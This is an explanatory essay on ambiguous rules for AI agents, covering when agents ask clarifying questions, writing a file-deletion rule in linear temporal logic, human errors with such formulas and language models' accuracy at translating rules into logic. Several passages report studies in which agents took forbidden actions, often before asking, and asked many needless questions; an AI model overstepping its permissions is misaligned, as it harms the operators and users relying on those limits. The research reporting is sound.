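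Some of this variation comes from the control program. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex program but in only 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference depends on whether the program gives the model a specific tool for asking. An operator may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more questions without changing the model.

Newer models do not necessarily ask many questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where these omissions were most common, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. According to The Decoder, however, Anthropic found that in everyday use its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks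 more often than people interrupt it.

### What a question is worth

Asking takes up the user's time, so an agent should not ask about everything. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's answer would settle the matter, a question is worthwhile when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose a question takes the user half a minute to answer. If restoring a wrongly archived email takes one minute, the agent should ask before archiving only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. If it might permanently delete a document that took eight hours to write, it should ask even when the chance of a mistake is about one in a thousand.

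The agents that Ji and colleagues tested, however, were barely more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have had little effect and in 64.0% when it could have damaged shared or live systems. The two conditions differed only in wording, and two of the three models were small ones from 2025, so current agents may be more careful.

Agents also have to recognise what they don't know. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, altered 300 programming and database tasks so that each contained three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions. Most became apparent only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. It identified 61% of the problems, and 54% of its questions were relevant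 to one. The drop in success is partly due to the benchmark's design, because an agent that missed one problem out of five still failed the task. The models tested are also several generations old. The weakness can be reduced, since Trinh and colleagues improved both the questions and the success rate of a smaller model by training it to ask.

Asking more questions does not always improve results. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from 100 tool-use tasks and let the agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more tasks when they could ask, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. Missing information is easier to ask about than a rule that can be read in two ways,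 so neither result shows how well questions would resolve ambiguous rules.

Many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary. Of the 609 asked in PersonaCUABench, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned something the user had left out. The rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Needless questions may also make useful ones less effective. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but a person who approves so many is likely to miss the occasional one that doesn't.

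A single line in the system prompt can change how many questions an agent asks. Pu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, but 124 when told that the user was very busy and wanted interruptions only to prevent factual failures. Being able to ask raised the agent's score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. An operator who writes "don't bother the user with details" is therefore also influencing how the agent handles ambiguous clauses, perhaps without realising it.

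In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, since the agents chose when to ask and may have asked on different kinds of task. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action, which a real user might not do. Many agents asked too late. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs that included a question, the agent asked its first question only after its first forbidden action.

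### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' guidance reflects roughly the same trade-off. OpenAI wants the assistant to check before it spends money, as in the London trip, but not before trivial actions, and leaves the cases in between to the model's judgment.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution encourages Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, it encourages Claude to avoid holding up the work, for example by making choices that are easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Claude must therefore estimate how likely it is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter, and the experiments suggest that agents have not been very good at either.

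An agent also can't always tell whom to ask, because the operator is the only person who knows what an ambiguous instruction means and is usually absent from the conversation. The constitution tells Claude to look for the best overall interpretation of an operator's ambiguous instructions, and generally not to raise the problem with the user unless the operator meant the user to see those instructions.

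The agent doesn't need to know which reading of the deletion clause the operator had in mind, because it can comply with both by asking the user to approve each deletion. The airline's agent can also comply with both readings of its policy, by refusing to change the flight, but that may deny the customer something the airline was willing to sell. The only person this agent can ask is the customer, who wants the flight changed and doesn't know what the airline meant.

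## Does writing a rule in temporal logic remove its ambiguity?

An operator can avoid depending on an agent's reading of a rule by writing the rule in temporal logic, where each formula has one exact meaning. But most rules begin as an idea or an English sentence, and someone has to choose the formula. If the sentence has three readings, it has at least three possible formulas, and the person who writes one may never think of the other two.

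### The operators

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators for order and time to ordinary logic. According to *Tempus fugit* (2026), a paper about a game based on LTL, Pnueli introduced it for verifying programs. The original version described infinite sequences of states, but many applications use finite sequences, which suit the record of a task that ends. Some versions also have operators for the past.

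Three predicates are enough for the deletion clause. Let $d$ mean that the agent deletes a file, $r$ that it archives one, and $a$ that the user approves. To keep the example simple, suppose that one event happens at each step of the trace. If $p$ and $q$ are any two formulas, the operators have these meanings:

| Formula | Name | When it holds at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| $X\,p$ | next | there is a next step, and $p$ holds there |
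| $F\,p$ | eventually | $p$ holds now or at some later step |
| $G\,p$ | always | $p$ holds now and at every later step |
| $p\,U\,q$ | until | $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every step before that |
| $p\,W\,q$ | weak until | either $p\,U\,q$ holds, or $p$ holds from now to the end |
| $Y\,p$ | previous | there is a previous step, and $p$ held there |
| $p\,S\,q$ | since | $q$ holds now or held earlier, and $p$ has held at every step after that, up to now |

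A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step. These operators replace the time variables in the airline example. If $m$ stands for changing the flight and $b$ for a basic economy reservation, the first reading of the airline's policy becomes $G(m \rightarrow \neg b)$. The second becomes $b \rightarrow G\,\neg m$ on a trace that starts at booking.

The difference between the two kinds of "until" matters for permissions. The formula $(\neg d)\,U\,a$ prohibits deletion before approval, but it also requires the user to approve at some point. A trace in which the user never approves therefore violates the formula, even if the agent never deletes anything. An operator who only wants to prevent deletion before approval needs $(\neg d)\,W\,a$.

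### Three formulas for one clause

The clause was "The agent may delete files in the project folder or archive them after the user has approved." Suppose the operator has decided that it prohibits acting without approval wherever it requires approval. It still has at least three readings. On the first, the agent needs approval before it does either action:

$$(\neg(d \lor r))\;W\;a$$

On the second, it needs approval only before archiving:

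$$(\neg r)\;W\;a$$

On the third, it needs a fresh approval for each action:

$$G\big((d \lor r) \rightarrow Y((\neg(d \lor r))\;S\;a)\big)$$

In the third formula, the part with $S$ holds if the user has approved and the agent has not deleted or archived anything since. The $Y$ applies this test at the step before the action, so the action itself is not counted. The $G$ applies the whole condition to every step, so the agent needs a new approval for each action.

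Two short traces are enough to separate the three readings:

| Trace | Approval before either action | Approval before archiving only | Fresh approval each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, delete, delete | satisfies | satisfies | violates |
| delete, approve, archive | violates | satisfies | violates |

Each column is different, so an operator who knows which verdicts they want on these two traces has chosen between the three formulas.

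The readings also differ in strictness. Any trace that satisfies the third formula satisfies the first, and any trace that satisfies the first satisfies the second. An agent that asks before every action is therefore safe whichever formula the operator meant. But a program that enforces the strictest formula will block work the operator wanted done if the operator meant the loosest.

There are further readings, because an approval in these formulas does not apply to any particular file. If the user approves the deletion of one draft and the agent deletes a different one, the trace satisfies all three. The operator could give each file $f$ its own predicates, with separate approvals $a^d_f$ for deleting and $a^r_f$ for archiving, and require the following for every file:

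$$\big((\neg d_f)\;W\;a^d_f\big) \land \big((\neg r_f)\;W\;a^r_f\big)$$

This matches the earlier rewording of the clause, which required approval of "that action on that file". But once the user has approved archiving a file, the agent may restore the file and archive it again without asking, because $W$ sets no constraint after the first approval.

The logic also does not determine what counts as a deletion. Two companies could adopt the same formula and reach opposite verdicts on an agent that moves a file to the recycle bin, because one records this as $d$ and the other does not. The domain ambiguities in "delete" and "approved" remain in the predicates after translation.

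### Students model a toy

*An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages* (Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues, 2001) tested whether translating requirements into a precise language makes people notice ambiguities. Students at two German universities (the paper gives their number as 17 in one place and 19 in another) worked in teams of two or three. Each team modeled a Tamagotchi, an electronic toy that simulates a pet, in a different one of seven languages, including UML, SCR and Statecharts. None of the languages was a temporal logic. They mostly describe a system as states and the events that move it between them, but like temporal logic, they force the writer to choose between readings of a requirement.

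The students worked from 42 requirements, most two or three sentences long. The researchers knew of 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts in them. They had written the document knowing that first drafts contain many faults, and found these through an intensive review and the students' questions rather than inserting them one by one. Each team spent at least 100 hours on its model. Afterwards the researchers went through the list of faults with each team and ran its model to see how the team had dealt with each one.

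All the teams were meant to report problems to the document's author, who played the customer and answered their questions. The four teams in Kaiserslautern did this, but the three in Munich had a tighter timetable because of different university holidays, so they had no time to write reports and wait for replies.

The Kaiserslautern teams reported an average of 14% of the ambiguities but 39% of the omissions. Omissions tend to interrupt modelling, because a model of a toy that responds to a button has to include some response. Ambiguities seldom do, because either reading produces a working model. The comparison makes omissions look somewhat easier to find than they are, though, because the researchers counted only those that a reader could spot without knowing the application.

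This table shows what happened to the 38 ambiguities in an average team's model. It leaves out one Kaiserslautern team whose model was not detailed enough to analyse.

| Outcome | With access to the customer | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| The model had the meaning the customer wanted | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| The model was still ambiguous | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| The model had a wrong meaning | 7.3 | 14.0 |

Teams with access to the customer misread about 20% of the ambiguities, while teams without it misread 37%. The second row is surprising because precise languages are meant to remove ambiguity. Perhaps some students named a state or event in the model with an unclear word and didn't define it, as someone might with $d$.

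The teams had resolved most of the ambiguities without asking anyone. Two of the Kaiserslautern teams resolved 57% of them correctly in this way, and the final interviews showed that the teams had often not recognised an ambiguity at all. The water tank engineers' disambiguation was unconscious too, but here it usually gave the right answer. Some of these choices may have been deliberate. A third team, which the researchers left out of the 57%, said it had reported only the problems it could not solve itself, and the other two may sometimes have done the same.

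The comparison between the universities is weaker than the paper suggests. Kamsties and colleagues call the difference in misreadings significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.49543, which would mean that a difference this large could easily arise by chance. A zero is probably missing after the decimal point, because the usual approximation gives about 0.0495 when there are three teams on each side and every Munich team does worse than every Kaiserslautern team. An exact calculation gives 0.10, the lowest possible two-sided value with three teams against three. The Munich teams also had less time and used different languages, and either could have contributed to their mistakes.

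The inspection paper that Kamsties and colleagues published the same year also gives a different figure for the share of ambiguities that people detected while using a specification language, 9% instead of 14%. Since 9% is also the share that stayed ambiguous in the Kaiserslautern models, the authors may have copied the wrong number. Both 9% and 14% are lower than the 18% to 25% that reviewers found by inspection. The inspection paper also states that people interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, but this figure applies to the teams that could ask the customer, and it includes the ambiguities that the customer explained to them. In Munich the share was 55%.

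Even with these problems, the experiment is good evidence that translating a rule does not reliably reveal its ambiguities. Each ambiguity that a Kaiserslautern team reported and resolved was also resolved without help by at least one Munich team, so none was impossible to get right. One team could overlook the ambiguity in a sentence, another could misread the same sentence, and a third could ask about it. Kamsties and colleagues recommend inspecting the prose before translating it and involving the customer during the translation. If the customer sees only the finished model, mistakes can survive because customers are reluctant to read formal languages. An operator who asks an engineer to formalise a deletion policy would be in the same position as the customer.

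### A speed limit in 52 programs

Programmers can interpret a law differently even when it only compares one number with another, as a speed limit does. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in a paper that Robohub lists as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers each write a program to enforce the speed limit. For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while another issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

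Part of the disagreement was about counting. Let $s$ mean that a reading is above the limit. The formula $G\,\neg s$ is enough to decide whether the driver ever broke the law, but a ticketing program also has to decide where one offence ends and the next begins. If each reading is an offence, the program counts the steps where $s$ holds. If a continuous stretch of speeding is one offence, it counts only the steps where a stretch begins:

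$$s \land \neg Y\,s$$

A driver who is above the limit at readings 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 gets five tickets under the first interpretation and two under the second. The programs that issued no tickets presumably allowed some tolerance, which amounts to a different definition of $s$. The tolerance was arguably justified, because the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

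The same choice arises if an operator suspends any agent that breaks the rules three times. If an agent deletes forty files without approval, one after another, the operator could count one violation of the deletion rule or forty.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point. One group worked from the letter of the law. A second also received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a third received the specification and a spoken briefing. Some students, particularly in the first group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. People who draft speed limits have generally been able to count on officers to ignore small excesses. Many company policies probably rely on similar discretion from staff,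 which a literal formula would remove without anyone having decided to.

### Mistakes in reading and writing the logic

People who have studied temporal logic also misunderstand its formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. Most of the questions concerned a simple device, such as a panel with three coloured lights. When translating English into LTL, students in the later rounds got 47% of their formulas wrong and researchers 28%. When translating LTL into English, the error rates were 23% to 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. An operator would need to do the harder task, writing formulas.

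The most common mistake in writing was to leave out $G$. In the deletion rule this would be disastrous. Without its $G$, the third formula applies only to the first step of the trace:

$$(d \lor r) \rightarrow Y((\neg(d \lor r))\;S\;a)$$

No step comes before the first, so this formula only prohibits the agent from deleting or archiving anything in its first step. An agent could list the folder's contents and then delete them all, and the checker would report that it had complied.

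Another common mistake was confusing $U$ with $W$. About half of the 57 students in one round, and nine of the eleven in another, described $U$ in English as if its second condition never had to come true. Someone with this belief might write $(\neg(d \lor r))\,U\,a$ for the deletion rule. The checker would then report a violation whenever a task ended without an approval, even if the agent had touched nothing. This mistake is less dangerous than a missing $G$, because people would soon notice the false alarms.

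The everyday meaning of "until" can also mislead people about the LTL operator $U$. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two sentences about a robot. If the robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, most people expect the motor to stop there. If the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it doesn't have to leave at that moment. In LTL, $p\,U\,q$ never requires $p$ to stop. An operator who writes "keep the account frozen until the customer proves their identity" probably wants the agent to unfreeze it then. With $f$ for frozen and $v$ for verified, $f\,U\,v$ would let the agent leave the account frozen for good, while $f\,U\,(v \land \neg f)$ would not.

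Experts make such mistakes too. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested people at a research symposium on temporal logic, who got 34% of their formulas wrong. The respondents may have rushed, because the organisers gave them only 15 minutes during the event, although some finished later. One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once. Fourteen people across the surveys wrote a formula that rules out red afterwards but not before. With $p$ for paying an invoice, their formula would be

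$$F\big(p \land X\,G\,\neg p\big)$$

An agent that pays the same invoice five times satisfies this, because no payment follows the fifth. The correct version also rules out earlier payments:

$$(\neg p)\;U\;\big(p \land X\,G\,\neg p\big)$$

On a finite trace, an agent that pays once and immediately finishes would violate even this formula, because $X$ requires a next step. Mistakes about the length of the trace were among the most common in the finite-trace surveys.

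Some of the wrong answers resulted from ambiguous questions. In the 2022 surveys, Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably took it to mean that the light starts off and then comes on. In one round, eighteen answers fitted an unintended reading of this kind. After the team reworded the questions, only one answer did in the next round, but the respondents had also changed from students to researchers.

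An operator could try to catch such mistakes by reading the finished formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this kind of checking with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. The study used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express measurements and time limits. Participants saw the map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for one team. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey them. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the sets of rules guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50%.

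Participants usually recognised rules that worked, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss. This is worrying because an operator who made the same mistake would approve a formula that permits what it was supposed to prevent. Knowledge of formal methods helped a little, but people who had it were especially prone to overconfidence. The task was harder than reading the deletion rule because participants had to imagine every possible plan on the map. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone but the authors.

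### Patterns and structured English

One remedy is to give writers formula templates so they don't have to build formulas from single operators. In the 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected specifications from industry and research and sorted them into recurring patterns, each with its own template. In the precedence pattern, $q$ must come before $p$, and the formula is $(\neg p)\,W\,q$. The first reading of the deletion clause is this pattern with "delete or archive" as $p$ and approval as $q$.

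An author who uses the pattern can't confuse the two kinds of "until" or forget a $G$. But the second reading uses the same pattern, with only "archive" as $p$, so the pattern gives the author no reason to notice the choice. Evidence on how well patterns prevent misunderstandings is also limited. Greenman and colleagues note in their finite-trace paper that work on pattern languages has not studied how people misunderstand temporal logic.

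Structured English puts similar restrictions on ordinary sentences. Engineers at Rolls-Royce developed EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which provides templates such as "When [event], the [system] shall [response]" and "While [state], the [system] shall [response]". NASA's tool for writing requirements, FRET, also has users fill in fixed parts of a sentence, such as the condition, timing and response, but then generates a temporal logic formula from them.

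In the EARS style, the clause might become "While the user has not approved, the agent shall not delete or archive files." Putting the condition first removes the attachment ambiguity, and the sentence is now a prohibition, like the earlier rewording. But it does not specify whether one approval covers every file. If the engineer filling in the template misread the original clause, the new sentence will be clear but have the wrong meaning.

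An operator can read structured English without learning LTL, but Siu and colleagues provide some evidence that this may not help much. They showed some of their rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. However, their English was a direct translation of complicated formulas. Sentences written from a template in the first place might be easier to understand.

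### Choosing between traces

Operators can avoid reading formulas altogether if a tool shows them example traces and asks which ones are acceptable. The method works best when the traces are ones on which candidate formulas disagree. For two formulas $A$ and $B$, let $L(A)$ and $L(B)$ be the sets of traces that satisfy them. A useful example is any trace in one set but not the other:

$$\big(L(A) \setminus L(B)\big) \cup \big(L(B) \setminus L(A)\big)$$

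If no trace satisfies one formula and violates another, the formulas mean the same thing and the choice between them doesn't matter. Otherwise, asking the operator whether such a trace is acceptable eliminates at least one candidate. An operator choosing between the three readings of the deletion clause would need to answer at most two such questions. If "delete, approve, archive" is acceptable, only the second reading remains. If not, the operator's answer about "approve, delete, delete" decides between the other two.

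Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a system that searches every formula up to a certain size. In their example, the user wants a robot to deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate formula requires only some delivery after each pickup. The system shows the user the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver", and the user rejects it, which eliminates that formula. The system found the right formula after 16 such questions when the user also explained in words what was missing from an earlier trace, and after 20 without that explanation.

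In tests on 36 target formulas, the system identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. It needed fewer than seven questions on average beyond an initial ten traces, even though some searches involved millions of candidates. But a program that knew the correct formula answered the questions, so every answer was definite and correct. The guarantee also holds only if the formula the user wants is among those the system searches.

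Prasad and colleagues tried a similar approach with people who knew essentially no LTL. Their tool starts with several candidate formulas, which can come from a language model, and adds variants containing common mistakes, such as a missing $G$. Participants only classified traces, and the median number of classifications was 13 with nine candidates, 10 with seven and 8 with three. That is more than the minimum, but it is modest work for a rule about deleting files. An operator who forgot the $G$ would probably see a trace in which the agent lists a folder and then deletes its contents without approval, and would reject it.

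This seems the most promising of the remedies because it can reveal a reading the author hasn't thought of, but it still depends on the predicates the engineer chose. An operator who sees "approve, delete, delete" may answer that it depends on what the user approved. A tool that allowed only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would force a wrong answer and lose the most useful information, which is that the formula needs to distinguish one file from another.

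## How accurately can language models translate rules into temporal logic?

A language model will return a temporal logic formula for almost any sentence within seconds, and an operator who can't read the formula will have little reason to doubt it. Researchers' accuracy figures for recent models range from below 50% to 100%. The range is partly due to how hard the sentences were, but much of it comes from how the researchers scored the answers and handled sentences with more than one reading.

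### From sentence to formula

Most translators follow similar steps, although a single request to a model may cover several of them. The translator splits the deletion clause into two actions and a condition, names a predicate for each, such as $d$ for deleting, $r$ for archiving and $a$ for approval, and combines these into a formula. A parser then checks the syntax and rejects a formula with an error such as a missing bracket, often giving the model a chance to fix it. In an experiment, the researchers then compare the formula with a reference formula that they treat as correct. An operator who needs a translator has no reference formula, so they can't make this comparison.

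The translator can settle on one reading of the clause as early as the splitting step. If it attaches "after the user has approved" only to archiving, every later step will run without errors. The parser will accept the result because every reading has a well-formed formula.

In 2023, Chen and others built an early translation system, NL2TL, by using large language models to create pairs of sentences and formulas and then training a smaller model on the pairs. Another early system from that year, Cosler and others' nl2spec, translated the parts of a sentence separately so that a user could correct one part without rewriting the whole formula.

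### Scoring the result

Suppose the reference is $G\,\neg d$, meaning that the agent never deletes anything, and two translators give different answers:

| Translation | Same text as the reference | Symbols that match by position | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\neg F\,d$ | no | 1 of 3 | yes |
| $F\,\neg d$ | no | 2 of 3 | no |

The formula $\neg F\,d$ rules out any step with a deletion, as the reference requires. The formula $F\,\neg d$ requires only one step without a deletion, so an agent could satisfy it by listing a folder's contents and then emptying the folder.

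Exact match compares the text, so it marks both answers wrong. This can hide most of a model's correct answers. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 matched the reference text in 21.3% of cases but gave an acceptable formula in 69.4%. Counting symbols that match by position is worse in this example, because it ranks the wrong answer above the right one. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure "formula accuracy", which readers could easily mistake for the share of correct formulas.

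Logical equivalence is a stricter test of meaning. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both, and a program can check this for temporal logic. But the program needs the same predicate names in both formulas. If the reference uses `discharged` and the translation uses `patient_discharged`, the program treats them as unrelated. Many experiments avoid this problem by giving the model the names, so they don't test whether it can come up with them itself, which an operator would need it to do.

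Another method runs both formulas on a sample of traces and reports how often their verdicts agree. This gives partial credit to a formula that is nearly right, but the score depends on the sample. The formulas $(\neg d)\,U\,a$ and $(\neg d)\,W\,a$ disagree only on traces with neither a deletion nor an approval. If 5 of 100 sampled traces are like that, the formulas agree 95% of the time, yet the one with $U$ would raise a false alarm whenever the agent deletes nothing and gets no approval. A formula that accepts every trace is useless, but it still scores 50% if half the traces satisfy the reference.

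Aruta and colleagues let their models choose predicate names, so they used model judges to decide whether formulas had the same meaning. They compared six judges with human experts on 598 translations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.59 for agreement with the experts. The newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.24, mostly because it rejected harmless changes to predicate names. The sample included extra cases on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher. Still, the same GPT-5.4 translations scored 85.6% when Llama judged them and only 63.4% when GPT-5.4 did.

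### How well current models do

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test of recent models in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated random formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), turned each into stilted English with fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the English. This gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 67.7% correct from instructions alone and 69.0% when the prompt included examples. GPT-5.5 got 62.8% and 66.8%.

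The largest of these formulas had 80 operators and predicates, with temporal operators nested up to nine deep. By comparison, the deletion rule formula that requires approval before either action has six symbols and no nested temporal operators. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. The length of the English sentence mattered much less, so a short rule can still be hard to translate.

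The paper that introduced VLTL, an older benchmark with only 43 simple formulas, reported accuracies of about 95% to 100%. But when Bayat and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on VLTL's requirements, it scored 69.0% without examples and 76.2% with them. They don't explain why these scores are lower than the original ones.

Faulty paraphrases caused some of the failures. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had mistranslated and rewrote them where necessary. They changed 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9.3 points without examples and 10.7 with them. This review could only raise scores, because nobody checked for faults in the paraphrases that at least one model had translated correctly.

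The models did worse when they also had to connect ordinary words to predicates. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated 48.4% of instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions. Bayat and colleagues then used a program to build controllers from the correct formulas it could handle. The program succeeded for 97.3% of them, and every controller it built satisfied its formula, so almost all the risk in this system was in the translation.

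Companies that don't want to send confidential rules to an outside service can run small models on their own computers. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses models of 4 to 14 billion parameters for this reason. Its system uses constrained decoding, which limits the model's output at each point to symbols that the grammar of LTL allows. It also searches a library for sentences similar to the rule that have known formulas, and adds these examples to the prompt. If the parser still finds an error, the model tries again.

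On 70 test sentences, the full system raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%. The share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%, so nearly six in ten valid formulas had the wrong meaning. The retrieved examples did more to make the formulas' meaning correct than the grammar did. The larger Qwen2.5-14B got the meaning right 68.5% of the time without the grammar in its prompt or constrained decoding, 50.0% with both, and 75.7% when examples were added.

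### When a sentence has several formulas

All these figures depend on the assumption that each sentence has one correct formula. Andresel and colleagues point out that even "every request is followed by a grant" has at least three, because the grant could come in the same step, in the next step or at any later step. In one of their tests, the reference formula for "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" was $G\,F\,s$, which requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. The model produced $F\,s$, which requires the system to reach a safe state at least once. This counted as an error, although many people would prefer the model's formula.

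Andresel and colleagues tested their system on 36 difficult sentences from the nl2spec project. It translated 18 correctly if only the expert's reading counted, and 23 if other plausible readings counted too. The researchers considered five of its 18 apparent errors to be reasonable interpretations.

The system did better when its library contained sentences like those in the test, because these examples showed which readings the expert preferred. With them, it matched the expert on 27 sentences, and only one other answer was a plausible alternative. One sentence had the form "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which could mean that neither holds or that they don't both hold. An operator might write a similar rule, "when the manager and the lawyer have not approved, the agent must ask". If only the manager has approved, the agent must ask under the "not both" reading but not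 under the "neither" reading. The system used whichever reading the stored example had, and changing the example changed the translation. An operator could therefore use the library to enforce a company's own conventions, but with a borrowed library the system would follow someone else's.

The conventions also differ between benchmarks. A prompt by Bayat and colleagues translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as $p_1 \rightarrow G\,p_2$. This formula has no outer $G$, so it applies only if $p_1$ holds at the first step. Andresel and colleagues' reference formula for the similar sentence "After $p$, always $q$" is $G(p \rightarrow G\,q)$, which applies whenever $p$ happens. Translated under the first convention, an operator's rule "if the user withdraws consent, from that point on the agent must not open the mailbox" would protect only users who withdrew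 consent before the agent did anything.

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, found the same kind of problem with the word "first". An agent's rule might be "First back up the folder, then delete the drafts." With $b$ for the backup, a loose reading requires a backup with a deletion somewhere after it, while a strict reading also prohibits deletion before the backup:

$$F(b \land F\,d)$$

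$$\big((\neg d)\,U\,b\big) \land F(b \land F\,d)$$

If the agent deletes one draft, makes the backup and then deletes another draft, it satisfies the loose formula but violates the strict one. The reference formulas in two standard datasets consistently followed the loose reading. Saha and colleagues argue for the strict one, because an author who includes the word "first" presumably means something by it. They removed the sentences affected by this choice and retested their translator, also called NeuroSTAR. Its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 96.4% on one dataset, where they had also replaced a few unclear words such as "there", and from 75.8% to 100% on the other.

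A simple model shows what an accuracy figure means in such a test. Let $t$ be the probability that the translator produces a formula for some reasonable reading, $u$ the share of sentences that are ambiguous, and $m$ the probability that it chooses the same reading as the reference. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = t\,(1 - u + um)$$

The percentages for the second dataset imply that 46 of its 95 sentences were ambiguous and that NeuroSTAR matched the reference on 23 of them. With $t = 1$, $u = 46/95$ and $m = 1/2$, the formula gives 75.8%. NeuroSTAR made no mistakes on the clear sentences but lost almost a quarter of the marks because its translations differed from the reference on one convention.

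AdaRule, a competing system that learns from training examples, scored slightly higher on the full dataset, at 78.9%, but lower on the clear sentences, at 81.6%. Its overall lead came from the ambiguous sentences, where it matched the reference on about 35 of 46, evidently because it had learned the dataset's convention. An operator who chose between the two systems by overall score would have picked the one that translates clear sentences less accurately.

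*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes another way to score translations of ambiguous sentences. Its checker certifies a formula if it matches at least one admissible reading, and can abstain when it can't decide. The formulas are in first-order logic, which has "all" and "some" but no built-in operators for time. Accepting any admissible reading is a fair test of whether a translator understands English, but it doesn't show that the formula has the meaning the writer intended. By this standard, a formula that requires approval only for archiving could pass as a translation of the deletion clause.

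Aruta and colleagues instead require every reading. Their translator is for strategic logic, which describes what one agent or a group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. Suppose a company has two reviewers and writes "every reviewer can guarantee that no fraudulent payment goes out". If $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle$ means "$A$ can guarantee that" and $f$ means that a fraudulent payment goes out, the sentence has these two readings:

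$$\langle\!\langle R_1 \rangle\!\rangle\,G\,\neg f \;\land\; \langle\!\langle R_2 \rangle\!\rangle\,G\,\neg f$$

$$\langle\!\langle R_1, R_2 \rangle\!\rangle\,G\,\neg f$$

Under the first reading, each reviewer can stop all fraud alone. The second requires only that they can stop it together, as they might if each sees half the payments.

Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences and the matching formulas for this study. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 translated 85.6% of the test sentences correctly, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the experts' sentences got 84.4%. The leading systems scored 85% to 88% on sentences with a single reading. On the 31 sentences with two readings, GPT-5.4 got 68% and the best small model 63%, despite instructions to give every reading. Their most common errors were giving only one reading and merging the two. The sample is small, but sentences with two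 readings are the more useful test for an operator, because a translator that returns both formulas shows the operator that there is a choice to make.

### Asking before translating

A translator could also ask whoever wrote the rule what it means. *ClarifySTL* describes a system that does this for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles measurements and time limits. The system first checks each requirement for vague expressions and asks the user for the missing details. If it then detects possible ambiguity, it generates several formulas, translates them back into English, compares the translations and asks the user about any differences.

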